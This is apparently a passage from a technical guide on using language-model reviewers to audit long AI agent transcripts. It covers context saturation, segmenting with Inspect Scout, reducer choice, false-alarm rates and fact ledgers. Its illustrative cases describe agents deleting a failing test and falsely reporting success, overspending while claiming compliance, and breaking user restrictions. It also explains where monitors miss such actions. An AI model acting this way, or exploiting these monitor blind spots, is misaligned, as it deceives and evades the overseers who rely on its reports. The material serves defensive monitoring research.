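Xu discovered this with a sign test, which needs only a count. Without any bias, the other customer's value would be the larger one about half the time, as with a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 3 is

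2 × (C(28,25) + C(28,26) + C(28,27) + C(28,28)) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.00003

where C(28,25) is the number of ways to choose 25 pairs out of 28. Xu then drew both values from a common pool and decided at random which belonged to the customer. Models that received the correct value from a database had previously appeared to reach 90% accuracy, but reached only 68% on the new examples. They had been relying partly on the size of the value.

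An evaluator can check a length test in the same way. If the harmful version is longer in 130 of 200 pairs, a reviewer could be right 65% of the time by always flagging the longer version, without reading either one. The same check works for the time of day, the tool used or the number of error messages. A program should also search the padding for accidental copies of the evidence. Xu's program found two.

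### Whether reviewers prefer longer runs

Reviewers that choose the better of two runs may favour one simply because it is longer. Wang and colleagues tested such reviewers on 1,171 pairs of agent runs. When the available tools were useless for a task, the reviewers often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. Wang and colleagues call this "effort bias". This bias would distort comparisons between agents that differ in how much they do, even if both transcripts are well within the working length.

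KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes a direct test for this preference. The tester adds redundant steps to a copy of a good run and asks the reviewer which version is better. The reviewer's trajectory-length bias is the share of cases in which it picks the padded copy. KC reports results only for ordinary text, not for agent runs. A 7-billion-parameter model chose the padded answer in 7.5% of English and 25% of Hindi comparisons. There were 40 comparisons per language, so these rates represent 3 and 10 cases, too few to establish how strong the preference is.

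Wang and colleagues' reviewers were also less accurate on long inputs. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several reviewers did worse than guessing. But inputs above 32,000 tokens were probably rare, because each had to include at least one unusually long run. No run was longer than 30,000 tokens, and most were far shorter. Reading the two runs separately would halve the input.

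*AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested reviewers that judge each step of a single run. On the longest quarter of runs, they were 4 to 13 points less accurate at judging steps and 11 to 22 points less accurate at finding the first error. The benchmark did not compare versions of the same run at different lengths, so the longest runs may also have been harder to judge for other reasons. Still, an audit meant to find where misbehaviour began may need a shorter working length than one meant only to detect whether it occurred.

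### Signs of saturation in live use

Even a well-tested reviewer may encounter transcripts that differ from those in the test. Its answers can provide some warning that it is overloaded.

One sign that transcripts are too long for a reviewer is that it cites only their beginnings and ends. The evaluator can check this by recording how far through the transcript each cited passage is. Some clustering is normal, because instructions are at the start and final reports at the end, so it is useful to compare long transcripts with shorter ones from the same agent. If a third of the citations come from the middle half of short transcripts but almost none from the middle half of long ones, the reviewer has probably neglected the middle.

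Another sign of saturation is a claim that no passage in the transcript supports. Dubois and colleagues note that reviewers sometimes report content that is clearly absent, and that requiring citations reduces the problem. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits they were given, requires every reported violation to cite the number of the tool call and the rule it broke. A program can check whether the cited call exists, and a person can check whether it broke the rule. If a larger share of citations fail these checks in longer transcripts, that suggests saturation.

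Citations are little help when a reviewer passes a transcript, but the evaluator can show the reviewer a passage from it in isolation. In the 600,000-token example, a program could list every command that deletes a file, and the reviewer would judge each one alongside the agent's instructions and final report. If the reviewer flags the deleted test in this short version after passing the full transcript, saturation probably caused the miss. The evaluator should run both versions several times, since verdicts also vary by chance, and have a person check whether something elsewhere in the transcript justified the deletion.

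## Reminders, repeated passes and reading in segments

If a transcript is longer than the reviewer's working length, an evaluator can improve how the reviewer handles the full text or give it less text at a time. With the full text, the reviewer can still compare a late action with an early instruction. Martin and Roger tried to improve reviews of full transcripts with more reasoning, reminders, reviews at several points in the run, and fine-tuning. Each method helped in some tests, but the gains were uneven.

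### Helping the reviewer with the full transcript

More reasoning usually raised recall, and it adds fairly little to the cost because a reviewer writes far less than it reads. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 models judged 305 runs of agents that operate a desktop computer, with inputs averaging about 145,000 tokens. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to maximum reasoning, its output rose from about 2,000 to 12,000 tokens per run, but the total cost rose only from $189 to $250. Its average agreement with human labels rose from 74.8 to 82.0 out of 100.

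However, Sol got worse at one of its four tasks, recognising when the environment made the agent's current goal impossible. Its agreement with humans fell from 67.5 to 61.9. Humans judged the goal impossible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. A safety reviewer that reasons for longer might similarly explain away a real problem, so the evaluator should test different reasoning settings rather than assume the highest is best.

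Martin and Roger found that models recognised an inserted command when the transcript ended right after it, so after every tool call they added a reminder to look for harmful actions. This helped with the inserted commands, which were easy to recognise, but not with firewall transcripts padded on both sides with 300,000 tokens of innocent work. This may be because a firewall change is harmful only if the task didn't call for it, and a reminder repeats the instruction without giving any information about the task.

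Reminders are still worth trying because they add so few tokens. A 40-token reminder after each of 100 tool calls adds 4,000 tokens, less than 1% of a 500,000-token transcript. The evaluator should mark them clearly as instructions to the reviewer, which may otherwise mistake them for messages the agent received.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a task, was less successful. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on inputs of up to 65,000 tokens. Training on inserted one-line commands mainly made the model better at finding similar commands. They also tried computer-generated business logs, such as records of spending approvals, with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. This made the model slightly better at finding inserted commands but worse on the firewall transcripts, and attempts to make the logs more varied didn't help. Martin and Roger consider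 neither training set good enough for a reviewer in real use, but they take the gains as evidence that models could judge long transcripts better than they do now.

### What repeated reviews cost

A reviewer can also reread the whole transcript after each new action, so each action is at the end of the input in one of the reviews. Martin and Roger found that more frequent reviews could raise detection, because the reviewer could see the harmful action while it was recent.

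This requires a lot of repeated reading. The table shows a run of 100 actions of 5,000 tokens each, at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens.

| Reviewer reads the whole history | Readings | Tokens read | Cost | Most text that can follow an action before the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action | 100 | 25.25 million | $202 | None |
| After every tenth action | 10 | 2.75 million | $22 | 45,000 tokens |
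| Once, at the end | 1 | 0.5 million | $4 | 495,000 tokens |

With *m* evenly spaced reviews and *s* new tokens between them, the total is

tokens read = s × m × (m + 1) / 2

If the reviewer rereads the transcript after every action, the total number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the run's length. A run of 200 actions would take 100.5 million tokens, about four times as many as a run of 100. Reviewing after every tenth action looks like a reasonable compromise, since it takes about a ninth as many tokens and each action is at most 45,000 tokens from the end of the transcript when the reviewer first sees it.

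Reviewers can still overlook an action even when it is recent. Martin and Roger's reviewers missed more harmful actions even when the firewall transcript came at the end of the input, after 800,000 tokens of innocent work. Repeated reviews reduce only the text after an action, so the text before it can still cause misses.

Repeated checks also give the reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm. Pramod and colleagues point out that flagging a run whenever any check flags it is the same as applying the threshold to the highest score across all the checks. Consecutive checks share most of their text, so they will often produce the same errors, and the false positive rate won't rise as fast as it would with unrelated checks. An evaluator can't calculate the rate for a whole run from the rate for one check, and has to measure it on complete benign runs.

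The other extreme is a reviewer that reads only the newest message each time. It reads every token once, 500,000 in total, and its context never fills up, but that context lacks the user's request and the agent's earlier actions. Splitting a transcript into longer segments is a compromise between this and reading the whole history.

### How Inspect Scout splits a transcript

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for transcript analysis that the company Meridian Labs built with UK AISI. METR also runs its reviewers with it. According to release notes from Meridian Labs (2026), it has split long transcripts automatically since March 2026. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes the process:

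1. Scout filters the messages. By default, it removes system messages, which usually contain the developer's standing instructions to the agent, and keeps everything else. The evaluator can also remove the agent's reasoning, or its tool calls and their outputs.
2. It numbers the remaining messages M1, M2 and so on. The numbering continues from one segment to the next, so M412 always means the same message.
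3. It cuts the transcript into segments that each fit within 80% of the reviewer's context window.
4. It asks the same question about each segment in a separate request. The default prompt, which Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* prints in full, asks for an explanation that cites message numbers and for the answer on the last line.
5. A reducer, the rule for combining the verdicts, turns the answers into one result.

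Scout bases segment size on the context window, which can be much larger than the working length. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1,000,000 tokens, so Scout would allow segments of up to 800,000 tokens and would not split the 600,000-token example. In the invented test used earlier to set a limit, the reviewer had a working length of 200,000 tokens and caught only 55% of harmful actions in the middle of an 800,000-token transcript. The evaluator can enter a smaller window, so Scout doesn't need a separate setting for working length. Entering 250,000 limits segments to 200,000 tokens, so Scout would cut the example into three or four segments.

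Filtering can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. If tool outputs make up 80% of the example, removing them leaves 120,000 tokens, which the reviewer can read in one go. It would still see the command that deleted the test and the agent's claim that all tests pass, but not the test reports, which might show that the deleted test had been failing. Removing the agent's reasoning is also risky, because in the coding session that Zhang described, the agent had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning.

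UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the institute's evaluation software, explains that the software keeps all the original messages when an agent compacts its history. Scout can therefore reconstruct the full conversation, and does so by default. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* describes how an evaluator can instead limit the review to the text after the last compaction, or to the last few stretches between compactions. This saves tokens but is a poor choice for a safety audit. If the agent in the example last compacted its history at token 450,000, a reviewer that read only the text after that point would not see the deletion at token 410,000 and could learn of it only from the agent's own summary.

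Compactions also seem like natural places to split a transcript, and Scout's tools can return the messages between compactions as separate segments. But by default, UK AISI's software compacts when the input reaches 90% of the agent's context window. For an agent with a window of 1,000,000 tokens, one segment could contain 900,000 tokens, far more than many reviewers can read well.

In large runs, the main agent often delegates parts of the work to sub-agents, and together the agents can use tens of millions of tokens. Scout can review each sub-agent's conversation separately, but it returns a list of results without combining them. It also skips small helper agents that answer a single request. An evaluator who reviews sub-agents separately has to consider that the user's rules may appear only in the main agent's conversation, and the action that breaks them only in a sub-agent's.

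### Choosing a reducer

Scout chooses a default reducer based on the type of answer. Some defaults work badly when only one segment contains the harm, as the following example with ten segments shows.

| Type of answer | Default reducer | Result if one of ten segments contains harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Any ("yes" if at least one segment gets a "yes") | Yes |
| Score from 0 to 100 | Mean | 14, if the harmful segment scores 95 and the others score 5 |
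| One label from a list | Majority | The label of the nine innocent segments |
| Several labels from a list | Union | Every label given to any segment |
| Form with several fields | Last | The answer for the last segment |
| Free text | Synthesis by a language model | Depends on what the model keeps |

A mean suspicion score of 14 looks harmless even when one segment scored 95, so a safety audit should replace the mean with the maximum. The default for forms is just as risky. It uses the last segment's answer as the result, so a violation that the reviewer reports in the third segment may be lost. The mean and the majority are better suited to questions about the whole run, such as how carefully the agent usually worked.

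A synthesising model receives the answer and explanation for each segment and writes one combined result. It can connect events in different segments, which the simpler reducers cannot do. But it doesn't receive the transcript. If the reviewer of the fifth segment considered the deleted test routine but left it out of the explanation, the synthesising model cannot find it.

A segment may also end up without a verdict. Scout retries up to three times when a content filter makes the reviewer refuse. If one of ten segments still has no verdict, the evaluator should record the transcript as only partly reviewed, not as clean, even if the other nine answers are "no".

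### How false alarms add up

An "any" reducer flags a run if the reviewer makes a mistake on even one innocent segment. If each segment has a false positive rate of *a* and the errors are independent, an innocent run with *k* segments has a false positive rate of

1 − (1 − a)^k

At 2% per segment, this is 18% for 10 segments and 33% for 20. To keep the rate for the whole run at 2%, the evaluator has to solve the formula for *a*:

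a = 1 − (1 − 0.02)^(1/k)

For 10 segments, the result is about 0.2% per segment.

Such a low rate is hard to verify. By the rule used earlier for audits that find nothing, an evaluator would have to judge about 1,500 innocent segments without a false alarm before we could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.2%.

In practice, errors on segments of the same run are not independent. If the reviewer wrongly treats a permitted tool as suspicious, it may flag every segment in which the agent uses that tool. The false-positive rate for a run of ten segments then lies between 2%, if the reviewer always flags all or none of them, and 20%, if no innocent run gets more than one false flag. As with repeated reviews, the evaluator has to measure this rate on complete runs.

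A stricter threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. In the next illustration, the reviewer gives a suspicion score to each of ten segments. The scores of innocent and harmful segments follow bell curves of the same width, with averages three standard deviations apart. Errors are independent. A "2% threshold" is the score that 2% of innocent segments exceed.

| Rule for flagging a run | False positive rate for the run | Recall if one segment contains harm |
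|---|---|---|
| Any segment exceeds the 2% threshold | 18% | 86% |
| Any segment exceeds the 0.2% threshold | 2% | 56% |
| At least two segments exceed the 2% threshold | 1.6% | 14% |
| Any segment exceeds the 2% threshold and a second reviewer confirms it | 2% | 79% |

Requiring two suspicious segments nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses most harmful actions that take up only one segment. Adding a second reviewer works much better. The calculation assumes that this reviewer dismisses nine out of ten false alarms and confirms 95% of correct flags. It adds little computation because it reads only the flagged segments. The calculation's weakness is that it assumes the two models make errors independently. Both may find the same innocent passage suspicious, and then the second check removes fewer false alarms.

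Splitting can also distort comparisons between models. If the false-flag rate is 2% per segment, an innocent run has a 6% chance of being flagged when it has three segments and an 18% chance when it has ten. A model that works for longer would therefore look more dangerous, whereas context rot often makes it look safer. If an evaluator starts splitting transcripts partway through a series of audits, a model's apparent misbehaviour may rise only because the method changed.

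### Connections between segments

Some violations are visible only when segments are read together. Suppose the user in the 600,000-token example writes at the start that the old programming library must stay installed because another team still needs it. Around token 530,000, the agent uninstalls it. The reviewer of the first segment sees the instruction but no violation. The reviewer of the last segment sees an agent removing a library its own program no longer uses, which is normal at the end of such a job. Both correctly answer "no" about their own segment, so the "any" reducer returns "no" for the run. A lower threshold would not help, because neither segment looks suspicious.

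Missing context can also cause false alarms. If the user had allowed the agent to delete outdated tests, a reviewer that didn't see this permission might flag an innocent deletion.

The result can also depend on where the cuts fall. In the original example, the deletion is at token 410,000 and the false report at token 600,000. With cuts every 200,000 tokens, both events are in the third segment, and the reviewer can compare them. With cuts every 100,000 tokens, the deletion is in the fifth segment and the report in the sixth. Shorter segments make each passage easier to notice but separate more of the passages that need to be compared.

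Overlapping segments help when related passages are close together. If segments are 200,000 tokens long and each repeats the last 20,000 tokens of the one before, any stretch of up to 20,000 tokens appears complete in at least one segment. For the 600,000-token example, this takes four segments and 660,000 tokens, or 10% more reading. But this overlap cannot guarantee that the deletion and the false report, which are 190,000 tokens apart, appear in the same segment. Guaranteeing that would require an overlap of 190,000 tokens, which takes 41 segments and 8.2 million tokens and would produce many more false alarms. The options Meridian Labs lists for Scout's segments do not include overlap, so an evaluator would have to program it.

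Cutting a transcript in sensible places avoids some of the damage without any extra reading. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) describes STITCH, a method for judging long runs of coding agents. Once a segment reaches a minimum length, STITCH ends it at the next safe point, such as after a tool has returned its output or when the user gives a new instruction. If no safe point comes before the maximum length, STITCH cuts there anyway. A reviewer therefore rarely sees a command without its result.

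In STITCH, the reviewer also writes a short summary of the state of the run after each segment and reads it with the next segment. At the end, a model judges the whole run from the scored descriptions of its parts. In the library example, the reviewer could note in the first summary that the old library must stay installed, and repeat this in later summaries until the agent uninstalls the library.

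As with compaction, the reviewer has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. A fact that one summary leaves out is missing from all the later ones. The reviewer must also read the segments in order, so the evaluator can't save time by processing them in parallel.

The CodeArts team built STITCH to choose good training examples, not to find harmful behaviour. A model with 30 billion parameters solved 43.4% of the tasks on a software benchmark after training on material chosen by STITCH, compared with 34.4% after training on material chosen by a more common method. The team did not test how much the summaries contributed to this improvement. The result is encouraging for training, but it does not show how many violations the method would find.

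### What to repeat in every segment

The task's rules should appear in every segment, because the evaluator knows in advance that they matter. If the developer's and user's instructions total 5,000 tokens, repeating them in three segments of the example adds only 10,000 tokens to the 600,000 that the reviewer reads. The reviewer of the last segment would then know that the old library had to stay installed.

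Scout does not do this by itself. It removes system messages by default, and if the evaluator keeps them, they appear only where they occur in the transcript, usually in the first segment. But the evaluator can write a function that builds Scout's question from the transcript. The function could put the system message and everything the user wrote before the question for each segment. It should include the user's later messages, because a restriction may come in the middle of a run.

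Rules can also appear where such a function would miss them. For example, a project file that the agent reads once, near the beginning, may forbid edits to a certain folder. The evaluator needs a summary or a ledger (a short structured list of facts from the transcript) to carry such rules forward.

Dubois and colleagues offer further advice on what to tell a reviewer. Several of their recommendations matter more when the reviewer sees only part of a run:

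- State that the task is to judge a transcript, and mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. Their own reviewer sometimes continued the agent's task instead of judging it.
- Define every category and give examples that do and don't belong to it. Separate requests should then apply the same standard.
- Add background that the transcript may not contain, such as the intended solution when looking for cheating.
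- Offer the category "other", so that the reviewer can report problems that the evaluator did not expect.
- Ask for the explanation before the verdict. This makes the verdict easier to check and can reveal that the reviewer misunderstood the question.

Dubois and colleagues present these as considerations rather than fixed rules and call for systematic research into some of them. The advice on marking the transcript's limits is especially useful for segments, because a reviewer that isn't told it is reading the third of four parts may conclude that the agent stopped before finishing its task.

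### When to keep the transcript whole

Dubois and colleagues also advise evaluators to split long transcripts, because reviewers often struggle with them, for example when counting events. They suggest reading only certain types of messages or only the last ten, and stopping once the reviewer finds what it is looking for. They did not split transcripts or stop early for their own refusal reviewer, because agents sometimes refuse at first and comply later, and they wanted to distinguish these partial refusals from cases in which an agent never attempts the task.

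Suppose an agent refuses in the first of four segments and then works seriously in the other three. If the question is whether the agent refused, the "any" reducer returns "yes". If the reviewer instead chooses a category for each segment, it may find a persistent refusal in the first and no refusal in the other three, and the majority reducer then returns "no refusal". The correct answer is a partial refusal, which the reviewer did not choose for any segment.

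A custom reducer could solve this problem. The reviewer would record whether the agent refused and whether it made progress in each segment, and the reducer would return "partial refusal" if both occurred somewhere in the run. Splitting can therefore work for some questions about the whole run, if the evaluator can break them into questions about individual segments. Dubois and colleagues give inconsistency across a conversation as an example of a signal that requires full context, whereas a tool that takes too long to respond is visible in a single tool call.

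In *OSWorld-Pro*, released in September 2026, researchers also tried smaller readings before returning to a single one. For every step of a run, the reviewer had to decide which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress towards it and whether the step completed it. Runs averaged 55 steps and 9 subgoals, and every step came with a screenshot.

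Wang and colleagues first used a separate request for each combination of step and subgoal, or about 500 requests for an average run, to find out which subgoals each step was aimed at. The requests could run at the same time, but they left out the order of the subgoals. An agent had to finish one subgoal before starting the next, and a reviewer given a single step had no information about what came before it.

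The researchers then used one request per step and included a list of the subgoals that earlier steps had worked on. This reduced the requests to about 55, but the reviewer had to process them in order, which took much longer. The reviewer also kept reusing the same information from earlier requests. In the final design, it received all the steps and screenshots at once and returned its judgements in a single answer.

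These are good reasons, but they concern the number of requests, speed and the order of the subgoals. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate the earlier designs were, so the study does not show that a single reading finds more than separate ones. At maximum reasoning, the best reviewer correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the human figure of 95.6%. It was much weaker at recognising impossible subgoals, scoring 61.9 compared with 91.6 for humans. Wang and colleagues suspect that this question is more subjective, and do not analyse whether input length played a role.

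Using a single request also limited which models could serve as the reviewer. Some requests contained hundreds of screenshots and were as large as 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted them. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors because the request was too large, contained too many images or exceeded the context window.

An average input of 145,000 tokens may be within a good reviewer's working length, in which case there is little reason to split it. An evaluator could read a 600,000-token transcript once in full to look for contradictions between distant passages, and separately in three segments of 200,000 tokens to look for harmful actions that are recognisable on their own. This would process 1.2 million tokens and cost $9.60 with Claude Fable 5.2. Context rot would still affect the full reading, so finding no contradictions would be weak evidence that the agent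 kept to its early instructions.

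## Judging from extracted facts instead of the raw transcript

A reviewer that reads a long transcript has to find the relevant facts and judge them in the same reading. An evaluator can separate these jobs by having one model extract the facts into a ledger and a second model judge the run from the ledger alone. A ledger may be only one or two thousand tokens long, so the second model can easily compare an instruction from the start of the run with an action near the end.

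### From transcript to ledger to verdict

Yang and colleagues tested this method on their simulated banking task. The first model reads the full transcript as a log parser or data checker and extracts specific facts, such as who received a payment or what restriction the user set. The second model receives only these facts and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5. They wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of their four kinds of violation, but used a single judging prompt for all four.

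In this invented example, a user asks an agent to repay three friends for a holiday and to spend no more than $600 in total. The run has 250 messages, most of them searches through emails. The first model reduces the run to six entries.

| Message | Fact |
|---|---|
| M1 | The user sets a limit of $600 for all payments together |
| M41 | The agent pays Ana $240, and the payment succeeds |
| M97 | The agent tries to pay Ben $180, and the payment fails |
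| M103 | The agent pays Ben $180, and the payment succeeds |
| M188 | The agent pays Chloe $210, and the payment succeeds |
| M250 | The agent reports that it stayed within the limit |

The second model adds up the successful payments, gets $630, and flags the run for overspending and for a false report. This works only if the ledger is complete. Without the entry for M188, the total would be $420 and the run would pass. If the ledger didn't record that the payment at M97 failed, the total would be $810, which would cause a false alarm if the limit were $700. A sentence such as "the agent repaid three friends" would be accurate but would give the second model no amounts to add up.

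### What the ledger improved

Beyond 50,000 tokens, the ledger raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap from about zero to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. For payments from a budget category the user had ruled out, the gap improved in all seven models. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the more complex violations.

The method also prevented the refusals that had left many split payments unreviewed, probably because parsing a log looks less like helping with money laundering. But the neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong, so the second model gave split payments low scores. For these cases, Yang and colleagues asked the first model for a spending category, a count and a list of payments, but not for the rule that the payments broke. Including the rule, as in the example above, might have helped.

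It is less clear that the ledger itself caused the improvement. The one-step reviewer looked for suspicious behaviour in general, while each extraction prompt named the exact thing to check, such as whether the recipient was correct. Yang and colleagues did not test a one-step reviewer with the same specific questions, so some of the gain may come from asking more specific questions.

For three of the four violations, the first model also returned a verdict of "pass" or "fail". The second model's scoring guide turned a pass into a 1 and a fail into a 4 or 5, so the first model, which read the long transcript, had already made the judgement. If every fail received a 4, a gap of 1.5 would mean fails were only 50 percentage points more common among harmful runs than among innocent runs.

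### Facts that never reach the ledger

The main objection to the method is that the first model still has to read the full transcript. If it overlooks the deleted test at token 410,000, the second model cannot find it either. The omission may also be harder to notice, because a short, orderly ledger looks complete.

One reply is that recording events is easier than judging them. *Write Once, Check Many* tested this with a 12-billion-parameter model that wrote ledgers for 900 transcripts without seeing the rules. The same model later checked each rule against the ledger alone. On four of eight sets of rules, it was significantly more accurate with the ledger than when it reread the transcript, and there was no significant difference on the other four.

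The ledger also helped with rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. With thresholds chosen to keep false positives below about 10%, the model caught 60% of these violations when it read the ledger and 6% when it read the transcript. A model with 31 billion parameters caught 45% when it read the transcript.

However, the small model did about as well from the transcript when it listed the relevant actions before deciding. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from extracting facts before judging them, which a reviewer can do in a single reading. The clearer advantage of a stored ledger is that the evaluator can reuse it. Checking eight rules separately took about 49,000 tokens per transcript with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading. Rereading used slightly fewer tokens for a single check, and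 checking many rules in one request can eliminate the ledger's savings. Ledgers are most useful when new questions arise after an audit, such as when an incident leads an evaluator to re-examine old runs.

The ledgers also lost many details. Across 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, prose ledgers kept that detail with the action in 71% of cases, compared with only 30% for ledgers with fixed sections. Most losses occurred when the model reduced repeated actions to a count. In one case, it summarised ten purchases in a single line and left out the amount that a spending rule depended on. If a rule depends on three payments and each has an independent 71% chance of keeping its amount, all three amounts survive only 36% of the time.

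Ledgers did worst when the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which also make up much of a coding transcript. In 159 runs of agents operating a computer, judging from the transcript gave an AUC of 0.90, and judging from the prose ledger gave 0.77. The study examined 20 harmful runs that the model caught from the transcript but missed from a ledger with fixed sections. In eight of them the evidence was missing from the ledger, and in six it was there but the model overlooked it. The other six misses had various causes, and in some of them the researchers could not find a harmful action.

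Some ledgers also didn't record who had acted. In a set of telephone support cases, customers could change their own settings, and a rule prohibited the agent from turning on roaming. In 14 runs that followed this rule, the prose ledger said that roaming had changed but not that the customer had done it. The model wrongly flagged 12 of these runs.

None of the main tests used transcripts longer than about 65,000 tokens, so they don't show how much a ledger would omit at 500,000. Within that range, performance fell with length about as much with the prose ledger as with the full transcript. The ledger's AUC fell from 0.90 on the shortest third of transcripts to 0.85 on the longest, while the larger model's AUC from the full transcript fell from 0.94 to 0.90.

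### Extracting by segment and checking the entries

The first model can read the transcript in segments. An evaluator could split the 600,000-token example into twelve segments of 50,000 tokens, extract facts from each, and join the lists in order. If each list is about 1,900 tokens, the combined ledger would be about 23,000 tokens.

Combining facts avoids a weakness of combining verdicts, which is that the reducer receives only each reviewer's conclusion. In the earlier example of the old programming library, the first list would record that the library must stay installed, and a later list would record that the agent removed it. The second model would have both entries, so neither extraction step would need to detect the conflict.

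This reply is plausible but mostly untested. In both Yang and colleagues' work and *Write Once, Check Many*, the first model read each transcript whole. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect support. It tested whether summaries kept users' standing instructions, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". In one set of agent runs, the best summaries kept about 90% of these instructions from 10,000-token inputs, and the share fell as inputs grew to 100,000 tokens.

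Another reply is that people or software can check each entry against the message it cites. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, automated a similar check for agents' summaries. Their software finds relevant passages for each entry, and a separate model estimates whether the entry has a source. These estimates distinguished supported from unsupported entries with an AUC of 0.905. Such a check can find invented facts but not omissions, because a missing fact leaves no entry to check.

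A program can reduce omissions by listing every tool call without using a language model. In *Write Once, Check Many*, such lists gave the best results for rules about a single action when the logs recorded the details of each call. The lists did no better than chance on one set of rules that required combining facts, partly because they left out the user's messages. A sensible design would have a program list the actions and a model extract instructions, permissions and claims.

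Giving the second model the full action log along with the prose ledger can make its judgments worse. In the study, adding the log lowered the AUC on rules that combine several facts from 0.78 to 0.69. Placing the log before the ledger reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

### Summaries of summaries

A summary also shortens a transcript, but its writer has more freedom to decide what matters. In *Write Once, Check Many*, a concise summary reached an AUC of 0.74 on rules about single actions, compared with 0.88 for the prose ledger. The ledger had to list every action with its target, amount and outcome, while the summary only had to describe what the user wanted and what the agent did. The ledger could also be longer, which explains part of the difference.

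Summaries can still reveal patterns across more text than a model could read at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looked for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first reduced each interaction, which could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. It then summarised hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report that cited representative interactions.

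This method suits harms that are visible only in aggregate. One click on a website button may be part of an ordinary software test, but thousands may be advertising fraud. The reports also assigned each case a level of harm, which helped decide what human reviewers should read. The system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, although its instructions did not explicitly cover them.

Human reviewers compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. These are good results, but a 2% failure rate on completeness would still leave about six incomplete summaries in a report on 300 interactions. A summary may also be more likely to omit a single harmful action in a coding run than the general purpose of an interaction.

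The reports on users were harder to check because they contained broader inferences. When a human reviewer agreed that a report suggested misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable, but this procedure mainly tests findings of misuse.

### Summaries written by the agent under review

When an agent compacts its history, it writes summaries to help it continue its task, so they favour goals, current progress and next steps over the details an auditor needs. An evaluator that reuses these summaries to save work may miss those details. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of tokens, and that both the length and the content of summaries become less stable as the input grows.

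Users' restrictions are especially easy to lose. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept on average only 17% of the standing instructions the researchers had inserted. In another experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without approval. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the restriction. A reviewer that read only such a summary would see that the agent was cleaning up an inbox but not that it needed approval.

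Extracting the restrictions separately and adding them to the summary raised the share kept to over 90%. An evaluator can do the same by extracting the user's rules in a separate step, so that hundreds of actions don't crowd them out of the ledger.

Agents' summaries can also contain claims with no source. Min and Chen examined 26,881 entries from a widely used compaction tool. They counted an entry as supported if it contained information from the environment's outputs or the previous summary.

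| Type of entry | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers, such as names and numbers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |

The shares are upper bounds because the model that checked the entries was strict. The user's original task also did not count as a source, so some of the "unsupported" requests may be correct restatements of it. An auditor should count the user's messages as sources.

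Even so, unsupported entries caused errors. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. In one run, a user asked the agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded this as a task to send the whole list, and the agent did so. The action matched the summary, so the mistake is visible only when the action is compared with the original messages.

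The AI Security Institute notes that some agents may also be more prone than others to misreport progress or omit important information. A summary is therefore useful evidence of what the agent claimed or had in its context, but evaluators need the transcript to establish what the agent did.

### Preparing evidence for human reviewers

Extraction can also help people decide which parts of a long run to read. Automated Information Triage, presented in a keynote at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is a method and review interface for this. According to ICML's *From Scores to Process Evidence*, experts first define the claim that the evaluation should test, what counts as success, and which milestones and files matter. Automated tools then search the transcript and the files the agent produced, and language models add judgements. The human reviewer receives an account of the run,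 its main decision points, and evidence linked to its source.

Involving experts before extraction is a good idea because they can specify which facts the tools must include. The keynote drew on a case study of AI research tasks, but its abstract gives no accuracy figures. It lists as open questions whether the extracted signals are valid, whether the method transfers to other tasks, and at what point helping a reviewer becomes judging for them.

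In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) report results for a related method that uses fixed rules to group an agent's actions with the requests that led to them and the responses that followed. Each piece of evidence includes its original text, an identifier and its location. No language model chooses what to include, but the result contains far more text than a ledger.

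Sun and colleagues tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The models saw only the earlier part of each session and had to identify the decision the user should check. Seven of the eight scored higher with the organised evidence than with the original text. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, from 0.38 to 0.48 out of 1. Some of the gains were small enough to be due to chance.

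### How to check an extraction

An evaluator can measure omissions and inventions on a sample of transcripts before relying on ledgers:

1. Choose transcripts of different lengths and draw random passages from the beginning, middle and end of each.
2. Have a person list the facts in each passage that matter for the audit's rules, without seeing the ledger.
3. Count how many of these facts the ledger contains, and note separately any that lack an amount, an outcome or the name of whoever acted.
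4. Trace every ledger entry to the message it cites. A program can check that names and numbers match, and a person can check that the entry describes the event correctly.

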